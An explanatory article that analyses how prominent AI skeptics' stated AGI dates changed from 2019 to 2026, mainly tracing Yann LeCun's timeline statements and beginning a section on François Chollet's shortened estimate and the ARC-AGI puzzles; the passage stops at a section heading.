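# Changes in the AGI dates stated by prominent AI skeptics, 2019 to 2026

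## What counts as a change in a stated AGI date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, company heads and journalists have tried to predict its arrival since the 1950s. By 2018 the research project AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Some of the best-known forecasts come from people who doubt that AGI is close. They include forecasters whose own calculations once pointed to the middle of the century or later, and critics of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and underlies almost all current AI.

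AI systems improved quickly between 2019 and late 2026, and several of these skeptics named earlier AGI dates than before. Some of them changed their minds, but a stated date can also change because the skeptic is using a different definition of AGI, making a different kind of claim, or speaking in a later year.

### AGI and human-level AI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could replace it in nearly any industrial or military operation, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, prefers "human-level AI", which some surveys also use. The two terms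 usually refer to the same thing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the word "general", arguing that human cognition is not general either.

Current definitions of AGI differ widely in what they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 57%. A system must match the adult across all the abilities tested, so one with expert knowledge but almost no long-term memory fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point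 about the models of 2024 and 2025. Someone who uses the economic definition might look at the same system and think AGI is nearly here.

People can set very different bars for advanced AI, as an exchange in November 2026 shows. An Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, completed with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk took this to mean that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that LeCun replied that the field still lacked robots that can match an 8-year-old and fully autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. He was asking for physical skill, which purely cognitive definitions of AGI leave out, and did not dispute the proof.

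Two people who agree about the technology can also give different years because they are dating different stages of it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

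Question wording alone can shift survey answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming humans "in every possible task" and 2116 for full automation of labor. Even specialists can mix up these conditions. Sarma and colleagues give roughly the first wording in their summary, but in a later chapter they describe the same survey as asking about a much easier condition, machines that carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

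Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, using the same definition and data, still reach very different AGI dates.

### Five kinds of statement

Public remarks about AGI dates come in at least five forms:

- A point estimate names one year or one number of years, such as "in about 2045".
- A range names two. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).
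- A median with probabilities spreads belief over time. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the essay *Biological anchors*. Her target was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- A lower bound rules out arrival before some year: "not by 2050".
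- A conditional estimate hangs on an "if": "ten years, if this new method works".

Lower bounds cause the most trouble with skeptics because they give no arrival date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited collection of public forecasts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had commissioned, treats "AI will not be here by 2080" as a claim that AI is less likely than not by 2080, and infers nothing about when it becomes likely. A critic who privately expects AGI in 2060 can say "not by 2030" in one interview and "not by 2040" in the next without changing her mind. She may just be repeating the year each interviewer asked about.

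A speaker who drops the condition from a conditional estimate has changed position, even if the number of years stays the same. Suppose a researcher thinks a new method has a 50% chance of working, and that if it works, there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. The chance of AGI within ten years by that route is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Quoting the researcher as saying "AGI in ten years" leaves out the condition and doubles the probability to 50%.

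Reducing a range to a single year loses information. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used the midpoint of each range and had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" gave a range or an end date. AI Impacts points out that a midpoint rule can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the two speakers probably mean much the same thing. It is safer to keep both ends of a range and compare each with the same end of the other range.

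### From horizon to date

Speakers usually give a horizon, the number of years they think remain. Horizons stated in different years are not directly comparable, so the first step is to convert each into a calendar date:

implied date = year of statement + horizon

real shift = new implied date − old implied date

A negative shift means that the speaker now expects AGI sooner.

If a hypothetical researcher said in 2024 that AGI was ten years away and in 2026 that it was eight years away, both remarks would imply 2034, so her date would not have changed. A headline saying she had cut her timeline by two years would be misleading, because those two years had simply passed. If she had said "ten years" again in 2026, her implied date would have moved two years later, to 2036. If she had said "five years", it would have moved three years earlier, to 2031, and the other two years of the drop would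 be elapsed time. The same correction applies to François Chollet's cut from ten years to five.

Forecasters sometimes convert between calendar dates and years remaining themselves. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra restated her 2020 median as about 2050, "30 years from posting, 28 years from now", before explaining how her timeline had since shortened.

When a stated date is a range, the subtraction applies to each end. In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, which implies 2030 to 2035. Tom's Guide reports that by October 2026 he was pointing to 2028 or 2029. The near end had moved two years earlier and the far end six, so most of the change was in the longest time he thought it might take.

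The formula can also be used to spot an old habit of predicting AGI about 20 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of the predictions they classed as expert fell 16 to 25 years after the statement, and that the non-expert predictions looked almost the same. Their comparison between experts and non-experts is invalid. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. When Armstrong regrouped the data, the clustering mostly remained, with AGI researchers, other AI researchers and futurists all still favoring dates 10 to 25 years away. People who always say "twenty years" push the date back one year every year. A skeptic who keeps the same date has already departed from that pattern by being more consistent,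 but does not expect AGI any sooner than before.

Small shifts deserve little weight, and a change of a year or two in an offhand interview answer is probably noise. "Ten years" is a round number, and someone who says it may mean anything from eight to thirteen. Even Cotra, who had built an elaborate model, said that her personal probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days and under different framings.

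### The releases used as markers

A change to an earlier date is more significant when it follows a new AI capability. Most of the releases below are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment.

- 2020, GPT-3 (OpenAI): picked up new text tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training.
- November 2022, ChatGPT (OpenAI): let anyone converse with an LLM, and reached 100 million users within two months.
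- March 2023, GPT-4 (OpenAI): solved novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, which led Bubeck and colleagues to write of "sparks" of AGI, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts.
- September 2024, o1 (OpenAI): the company's first reasoning model, an LLM that works through a problem at length before it answers.
- December 2024, o3 (OpenAI; announced, with release to follow): scored around the human mark on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to defeat memorization.
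- 2025, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex: edited files, ran tests and corrected their own errors over many steps. By December the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take people nearly five hours.
- February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex: launched within minutes of each other, the second with OpenAI's claim that the model had been instrumental in creating itself.
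- September to November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its successors, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2: stronger agents for long computer tasks. In the same autumn a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The markers work well up to 2024 but badly after that. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts a combined 44 major models launched by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one a week. Any statement from 2026 therefore falls within days of a launch, so timing alone cannot show which model, if any, influenced the speaker.

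### The test for a shift

A stated date counts as changed when the old and new statements use the same definition of AGI, are the same kind of statement, rest on the speaker's own words, and imply different dates after accounting for the time between them. If the definition or the kind of statement has changed, the dates are not comparable, so the entry is "unclear".

Changes also differ in whether the speaker acknowledges them. An acknowledged update is one that the speaker describes as a change of mind, preferably with a reason. For example, Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who had offered to bet against people with short timelines, wrote "I've modified my views substantially" in *Updating my AI timelines* and listed his reasons. An unacknowledged shift is one that appears in the speaker's dated statements but that the speaker denies or doesn't mention. It isn't necessarily dishonest, since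 the speaker may have forgotten the earlier statement or started to mean something else by AGI without saying so.

A speaker's own words matter because much of the record reaches readers through headlines. The Hassabis report quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer," but the years 2028 and 2029 are the reporter's paraphrase. The same article gives his previous estimate as both three to five years and five to ten, so the size of the change depends on which estimate one starts from.

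Old quotations are also republished. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". A hurried reader could mistake the remark for his current view and its claim about delay for a forecast.

### Whose dates, and what the choice distorts

The relevant people fall into two groups. The first consists of public critics of deep learning, or of the claim that scaling it up leads to AGI: LeCun, Chollet, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Andrew Ng, and, only from 2025, Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton. The second consists of researchers who published dates decades away but had no general objection to deep learning, chiefly Cotra, Barnett and Ege Erdil.

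A dozen names is a tiny sample of well over a thousand predictions, and the names were selected for fame. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives reasons to expect voluntary public statements to be biased toward early dates. People with unusual views are more likely to voice them, and an imminent AGI makes a better story than a distant one. The estimated effect on the median is less than a decade.

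Who gets counted matters more. In the AI Impacts dataset, the median date in statements made since 2000 is 2033 for people who work specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes part of this difference to optimists being more likely to enter the field.

Some of these pressures work in the opposite direction for skeptics. People who collect predictions tend to leave out predictions that something won't happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. AI Impacts notes that the dataset recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. Steady doubt is therefore recorded less often than a change of view, and journalists have more reason to quote skeptics who have changed their views than those who have repeated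 them.

Choosing people because their early dates were late adds another distortion. Some of those dates were extreme partly because of chance differences in mood or phrasing, so the same people's later answers would drift toward the average even if AI had not progressed. Company heads also have motives that affect how they talk about AGI. Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously.

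The meaning of "skeptic" has also changed. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Erdil as a good example of someone with long timelines because his median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, about 20 years away. Cotra's 2020 median was 30 years away. A list of skeptics made in 2025 therefore includes people whose dates would have seemed early to the skeptics of 2019.

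## Yann LeCun's estimates of human-level AI, 2019 to 2026

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He started Facebook's AI research lab, FAIR, in 2013, later became Meta's chief AI scientist, and left in late 2025 to build a startup. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026) is a conversation in which he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match people in every domain. He doubts that LLMs will get there or that it will happen soon.

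The table lists his main public statements about timing. Quotation marks show words that reports or transcripts attribute to him directly, and the other entries are summaries.

| Date | Venue | Words | Hedge | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Facebook post on GPT-3 | Scaling up language models will not produce intelligent machines | None | None |
| June 2023 | Remarks to the press | Years or perhaps even decades | Open-ended range | No single year; "decades" means 2043 or later |
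| December 2023 | LinkedIn | "clearly not in the next 5 years" | None | After 2028 |
| March 2024 | Lex Fridman's podcast | "at least a decade and probably much more" | Problems nobody has met yet | 2034 at the earliest, probably much later |
| October 2024 | Hudson Forum talk | "years to decades"; "years", "if not a decade", for his own design to work | Depends on a new method | From the late 2020s to 2044 or later; about 2034 for the design |
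| November 2024 | Podcast, as reported | "quite possibly within a decade" | "quite possibly" | Possibly by 2034 |
| January 2025 | Davos | A new AI paradigm in three to five years | Dates the method, not human-level AI | 2028 to 2030 for the method |
| April 2026 | Lecture at Brown University | "on a good path" within five years, "but not yet at human intelligence" | "At the very best" | After 2031 |
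| June 2026 | VivaTech conference | "not going to happen next year" | None | After 2027 |

None of these entries names a year. The statements of December 2023, March 2024, April 2026 and June 2026 are lower bounds.

### No date before 2023

Between 2019 and 2022, LeCun argued mainly about how to reach human-level AI. In October 2020, he wrote on Facebook that people expected far too much of GPT-3. He compared scaling up language models to building airplanes that fly ever higher in the hope of reaching the moon. The airplanes would set records, but getting there would take a different approach. He did not say when that approach would arrive.

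In 2022 LeCun made a claim that was easier to check. He said that no text in the world explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly. His prediction was clearly wrong on a point close to the center of his case, since his long timelines depend on the idea that text teaches little about the physical world. The error doesn't refute that idea entirely, because answering a question about a table is much easier than getting a robot to clear one.

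LeCun's statements about timing begin in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, probably because journalists had started to ask. In June, the business and technology site Verdict reported that he thought AI would need years or perhaps decades to reach human level. That wording is Verdict's paraphrase, and it is broad enough to fit almost every forecast at the time.

LeCun first gave a firm number in December 2023. He had told CNBC that he doubted AGI would come soon, and he then explained on LinkedIn that "not any time soon" meant at least five years, according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just predicted that AI would match human intelligence within five years. LeCun was contradicting that forecast and others like it, so the five-year figure may well be Huang's rather than LeCun's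 own estimate.

Some wikis list LeCun as expecting human-level AI in 50 years or more. None of the dated statements in the table gives that figure, and the longest horizon is an unspecified number of "decades". The wiki entries may help locate an original remark, if one exists, but they can't support a claim that he cut his timeline from 50 years to ten.

### Why he expects a long wait

The fullest account of his reasoning is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. LeCun said that intelligent animals can understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason and plan, and that LLMs have none of these abilities, or only very primitive versions. He thinks part of the problem is that an LLM generates text one word fragment at a time, adding each to the input before picking the next, with no separate step in which it plans the whole answer.

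He also has an argument about the amount of data. An LLM of that period learned from roughly 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of about two bytes each. That makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through. A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second. So the child's eyes have taken in:

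16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is almost 60 times as much as the text. LeCun gave the same calculation to TIME in January 2024 and put the ratio at 50. (The printed interview has 60,000 hours at one point. That looks like a slip, since it would make the total almost four times larger.)

Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may carry far more than a byte of vision. TIME's interviewer objected that text holds the history of human knowledge, while a small child learns only basic facts about space and objects by seeing. LeCun answered that most of what people know never gets written down, because they learn it before they can speak.

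LeCun's own research raises a further problem for the calculation. He argues that a good AI system should ignore most visual detail, such as the texture of a carpet, because no one could predict it. If that is right, most of those 10¹⁵ bytes are not worth learning from, and the ratio of 60 greatly overstates the child's advantage. People born blind also grow up as intelligent as anyone else. The comparison gives some reason to think that text leaves things out, but it can't be used to estimate how many years it will take to add them.

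#### Animals first

LeCun often mentions Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and calculus are easy for computers, but things people do without thinking are hard. He told Fridman that LLMs can pass the bar exam, yet no machine can learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old does, or to load a dishwasher after seeing it done once, as a 10-year-old does.

LeCun concludes that AI has to match simpler animals before it matches people, though the animal he names varies. In June 2023 it was a rat, according to Verdict. At FAIR's tenth anniversary later that year it was a cat or a dog, and OODA Loop reports that he expected AI to reach that level years before human level. Speaking with Fridman, he named a cat or a parrot. When a departing OpenAI researcher called in May 2024 for urgent work on controlling AI far smarter than people, LeCun replied on X that the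 field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat.

LeCun uses "cat-level" to describe a system that has all the main ingredients of intelligence, including a model of the world, memory and planning, but in smaller amounts than a person. He told TIME that even this needed techniques that researchers didn't have, and that human-level AI was therefore "still very far" away. This gives him a lower bound on the timeline, because human-level AI can't be close if the cat stage hasn't started and the steps after it take years.

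The order of stages also explains why he avoids naming a year. He told Fridman that human-level AI is "not going to be an event", because it will arrive gradually as systems improve. On this view, it is reasonable to say that AGI has no exact date.

LeCun's expected order, with cat-level AI coming before human-level AI, might only hold for systems built the way he wants to build them. LLMs write working software and prove theorems without anything like a cat's sense of how objects move, so someone who uses a purely cognitive definition could declare AGI reached before any system has that sense. LeCun's reply to Musk in November 2026, about robots that can't match an 8-year-old, shows that he would not accept this. Part of the gap between his dates and those of the AI companies therefore comes from what he requires of human-level AI, and better evidence about LLMs wouldn't close that part.

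#### Problems nobody has met yet

LeCun's other reason for long horizons is that researchers underestimate the work. He told Fridman that getting world models, memory, reasoning and planning to work together would take "at least a decade", and probably much longer because there are many problems "that we have not encountered". He said he had heard people claim for 12 or 15 years that AGI was around the corner, and that they had always been wrong. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he made the same argument two years later, saying that the job had always turned out to be harder than expected in 70 years of AI research.

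LeCun's estimates are often lower bounds, probably because a forecast based on known unsolved problems leaves out the time needed for any unknown ones. For example, a researcher who knows of five problems and expects them to take two years each, one after another, would estimate ten years. Any problem missing from her list would add to that.

The argument is reasonable, but LeCun has also been surprised by progress. He told Manyika that he had pushed for years for self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, but had not expected it to succeed mainly on text. He was surprised that something as simple as predicting the next word worked so well. Before that, he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, hoping that a system that could do so would understand how the world works, but video proved much harder than text.

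Progress on text was much faster than LeCun expected, and progress on video was much slower. He thinks human-level AI depends on video, so his dates for it change with progress on video and hardly at all with progress on text.

In the Fridman interview he also said that computers were still far from the computing power of the brain and might match it "in the next couple of decades". He said that a graphics chip uses up to a kilowatt while the brain runs on about 25 watts, and guessed that it would take 100,000 to a million such chips to equal one brain. He presented this mostly as an obstacle to making human-level AI cheap and common, so it isn't an estimate of when the first system will arrive, but it does suggest that he expected at least some of the progress to take decades.

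### World models and JEPA

A world model predicts how an action would change the current state of the world. People seem to do this in their heads. TechCrunch's *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’*, on LeCun's Hudson Forum talk of October 2024, gives the example of a messy bedroom. You can picture how picking up the clothes would change the room, so you don't need to try several methods to find one that works. An AI with a world model could plan in the same way. Its designers would give it a goal, such as a clean room, and limits, such as not hurting anyone, and it would search for a sequence of actions whose predicted result satisfies both. LeCun described this design in a 2022 paper.

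The difficulty is learning the model. The obvious method is to show a system part of a video and train it to generate the rest, much as an LLM learns to generate the next word. With text, the system can give a probability to every word in a finite dictionary, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible video frame. LeCun told Fridman that years of attempts to learn from video by filling in missing pixels had been "a complete failure".

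His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the input into an abstract representation, which is a list of numbers that keeps the important information and drops the rest. It does this for both the full input and a damaged or incomplete version of it. A second network, the predictor, then tries to predict the representation of the full input from the representation of the damaged one. Training reduces this error:

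error = distance between predictor(encoder(damaged input)) and encoder(full input)

The system does not have to predict the pattern on the carpet, because the encoder can leave it out. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. The risk is "collapse", in which the encoder ignores its input and always gives the same output, so the error falls to zero but the system learns nothing. Much of the research is on preventing collapse while keeping as much useful information as possible.

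This work was at an early stage when he gave most of his estimates. In March 2024 he described V-JEPA, a version for video that his team had published the week before, as a first step. He said he didn't know when such research would reach Meta's products because a few breakthroughs had to come first. At the Hudson Forum he admitted that researchers had made little progress on turning world models into real systems.

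LeCun doesn't think that reasoning models remove the need for any of this. In his conversation with Manyika, he described systems in which an LLM writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. He said these are no longer pure LLMs and accepted that they search for answers, but he called the search very primitive and said it should take place among abstract representations instead of words. This is a smaller objection than his March 2024 claim that LLMs "can't really reason". His view of what LLM-based systems can do had changed, but he did not give a new date for human-level AI.

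### Did his timeline shorten in late 2024?

People who say that LeCun shortened his timeline usually rely on two statements from 2024. In March he said human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". In November, a report on a different podcast quoted him as saying it was "quite possibly within a decade". Taken literally, the March statement puts arrival no earlier than 2034, while the November statement gives a good chance of arrival by 2034. The eight months between them are not enough to explain the difference.

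The change between March and November looks smaller for several reasons. The March remark was mostly a lower bound, while the November remark gave a rough chance of arrival before a date. They also answered different questions. Fridman began by noting LeCun's habit of saying that AGI isn't coming soon and asked for the intuition behind it, which invites a defense of long timelines. About five minutes earlier in the interview, LeCun, then in his early sixties, had said of his own research that he saw a path to human-level intelligence and hoped to succeed before he had to retire, so he was already optimistic in March.

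TechCrunch's article on LeCun's Hudson Forum talk of October 2024 quotes him as saying that human-level AI was "years to decades" away. Verdict had reported almost the same phrase in June 2023, so by this measure his range had not moved closer to the present. The talk is often taken as the halfway point, with human-level AI ten years away, and the TechCrunch headline said that it "might be 10 years out". But in the quotation under the headline, LeCun said it would take years, if not a decade, before "we can get everything here to work", where "everything" seems to mean the parts of his proposed design. In March 2024 he had said that getting such systems to human scale and performance would take quite a while even after they could learn from video.

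His posts on X from that period help to reconcile the statements. He wrote that his estimate had a "long tail", meaning that human-level AI could arrive much later than the most likely dates but not much sooner. Suppose, for example, that someone in 2024 gives it a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, a 30% chance in the ten years after that, and a 40% chance of taking even longer. She could say "quite possibly within a decade" and also that it will probably take much more than a decade, since her median date is about 2041 if the chance is spread evenly over the second decade. Only the words "at least" in LeCun's March statement would conflict with her estimate.

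If LeCun held a view like this all along, the change in 2024 was that he stopped ruling out human-level AI within ten years, which would be a modest shift. A headline such as "LeCun now expects human-level AI by 2034" would exaggerate it.

#### His claim to agree with Altman and Hassabis

LeCun said in late 2024 that his estimate was not very different from those of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis. Altman had written that September about "a few thousand days". If this means two or three thousand, it is about five and a half to eight years, or roughly 2030 to 2032, which overlaps with "within a decade". However, Altman was writing about superintelligence, which he called a possibility, and news reports presented this as a forecast for AGI. Altman's date for AGI would have been earlier, and his agreement with LeCun weaker.

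The comparison with Hassabis was fairer in autumn 2024, when he said AGI could come in as little as ten years, very close to LeCun's "quite possibly within a decade." By January 2025 Hassabis was saying three to five years. He returned to a longer range that December, but in May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and by October, according to Tom's Guide, 2028 or 2029. LeCun's remarks at Brown in April 2026 ruled out anything before 2031, at least two years after Hassabis's latest date.

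The claim of agreement also left out the long tail of later dates. Two people can both think AGI is quite possible within ten years, while one is nearly certain it will arrive within 15 and the other thinks it could easily take 40. LeCun's posts about the long tail suggest that he differed most from the company heads on this point, which a comparison of their earliest dates wouldn't show.

#### Whether he called it an update

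LeCun does not describe a change of mind in any of the statements in the table. When he compared his view with those of Altman and Hassabis, he presented it as already consistent with theirs. He also didn't credit any model release with changing his view. At the Hudson Forum, a few weeks after OpenAI launched the reasoning model o1, he said that current AI could not remember, reason or plan at a human level. When he sounded more hopeful, as with Fridman in March, he was talking about his own line of research.

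By the test used for every speaker, it is unclear whether LeCun's estimate changed in late 2024. The target was roughly the same, but the kind of statement changed, and the November wording comes from a report of a podcast. Most likely, his emphasis softened a little and he saw no need to mention it.

### Davos to VivaTech, 2025 and 2026

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that a new AI paradigm would replace existing LLMs within three to five years. He thinks progress toward human-level AI can only start once a better method arrives, so this was not a prediction of human-level AI between 2028 and 2030. A month later he told AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Fortune (2025) added that most academics in the field seemed to agree with him.

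LeCun worded his estimate most carefully in his Brown lecture of April 2026. He said that in the very best case, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence, but would not yet have reached it. Human-level AI before April 2031 would therefore surprise him even if everything went well.

In December 2023, about two years and four months before this statement, he had also ruled out human-level AI within five years, so his lower bound moved later by that interval. Compared with March 2024, when he ruled out anything before 2034, the bound moved about three years earlier. Neither comparison is much evidence of when he expects human-level AI, because a person who is sure it won't come before 2034 is also sure it won't come before 2031, and "five years" is a natural number to pick in a lecture.

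By April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had released coding agents that worked on a task for hours. LeCun said in the lecture that almost no agents could predict the results of their own actions, which he considered a bad and possibly dangerous way to act. After two years of fast progress, he was criticizing different examples but had not shortened his estimate of the time left until human-level AI.

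At VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, LeCun said on 17 June that "a country of geniuses in a data center" would not exist in the following year, according to Observer. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so LeCun was again giving a lower bound in response to someone else's forecast. He also said that building better language models could be one path beyond current systems, but "kind of a slow way". This was milder than his usual position, to which he soon returned. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called LLMs a dead end a few weeks later. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he said that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

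In October he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun has said for years that AI smarter than people would still do what people tell it to, so his lack of concern shouldn't count as evidence that he expects human-level AI to be far off.

### AMI Labs and the meaning of his dates

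LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), grew out of a project at FAIR. He told the VivaTech audience that Mark Zuckerberg had supported the project, but that it made sense to leave when Meta's priorities moved toward catching up with its competitors. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation. Observer calls this the largest seed round, or first major investment, in European startup history. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, FAIR's former head of engineering, runs the company. The company aims to build world models for industry, robotics, wearable devices and health care.

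LeCun's dates are hard to compare because he has used "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) in two senses. In his conversation with Manyika, he uses it for the kind of intelligence seen in animals and people, and says that it doesn't have to reach the human level. A cat-like system would qualify. In March 2024, though, he spoke to Fridman of "AGI or human-level AI or AMI, whatever you want to call it", as if they were the same thing. If LeCun announces that AMI has arrived, the system may fall far short of the human-level AI that his 2024 estimate was about. A prediction that AMI is five years away wouldn't shorten that estimate either.

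His rejection of the term AGI is less of a problem. He told TIME in January 2024 that he hated the term. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris in February 2025 where he called it "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialized, and in July 2026 he again objected to the "G" because human intelligence isn't general. He also told Manyika that people really mean human-level AI when they say AGI. His dates for human-level AI are therefore comparable to other people's dates for AGI, except that he expects physical competence as well. His view that there is no such thing as AGI is not a forecast that human-level AI will never come.

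The company also gives him a financial interest in the answer. At FAIR's anniversary in 2023 he made this point about Jensen Huang, saying that the more people believe AGI is near, the more chips they have to buy from Nvidia. The same kind of question applies to LeCun. AMI Labs benefits if investors believe that LLMs will stall, and he told the Brown audience that it was "complete BS" to count on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence. It also benefits if they believe that world models will pay off within a reasonable time. The first belief favors long timelines for everybody else's AI and the second favors short timelines for his. (Nvidia, as it happens, is one of the investors.)

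LeCun criticized the scaling of language models in 2020 and published his alternative design in 2022, before his company existed, so the money it raised can't explain where those views came from. The money could affect how he talks about timing now. At VivaTech he said that his approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", a typical claim for a founder. But eleven weeks earlier, when the company had already raised a billion dollars, he told a lecture audience that five years would not be enough to reach human-level AI even in the best case.

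## François Chollet's cut from ten years to five

François Chollet wrote Keras, a popular deep learning library, and worked on AI at Google until late 2024. He now has his own research lab, Ndea. With Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, he also set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the ARC-AGI tests. Unlike LeCun, he has said outright that his AGI date changed. In August 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from about ten years to about five, after seeing a kind of progress that he had said in advance would impress him.

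### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet set out his definition of intelligence in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a high score on a task tells us little, because a system can reach it through enormous amounts of practice or through knowledge that its designers built in. He cared about how efficiently a system learns things it wasn't prepared for. Leaving out the weight he gives to each task, his formula comes to roughly this:

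intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalization difficulty measures how much a task differs from what the system has already seen, and the average covers tasks that the system learns to a set standard. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in a new game, one after half an hour of play and the other after 3,000 hours. They are equally skilled at the game, but the faster learner is much more intelligent by this measure.

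Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. It is a set of about 1,000 puzzles. He described the format in a June 2024 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small colored grids, and each pair shows an input and its correct output. The solver works out the rule from these pairs and applies it to a new input.

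In a typical puzzle, the example inputs might show green outlines on a black background, and the outputs show the same outlines with the inside of each closed one filled in yellow. The new input has larger, odder shapes, and one outline has a gap. The solver must fill in every closed shape and leave the open one alone. Nobody explains the rule, and the solver needs only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which a child of four or five already has.

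He told Patel that average people scored about 85% and that any smart person should manage 90 to 95%. LLMs did very badly. Patel suggested that they might be struggling because they received each grid as a string of digits. Chollet answered that LLMs handled the same strings well after training on similar puzzles, so they could read the grids but failed because the rules were unfamiliar.

His idea of AGI is therefore stricter in one respect than the economic definitions. He agreed with Patel that memorization could automate "almost anything" as long as the work never changed, but said this still wouldn't be intelligence. If AI took over most office work by 2030 but couldn't learn an unfamiliar job quickly, it would probably qualify as AGI under RAND's definition but would not under Chollet's.

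### The interview of June 2024

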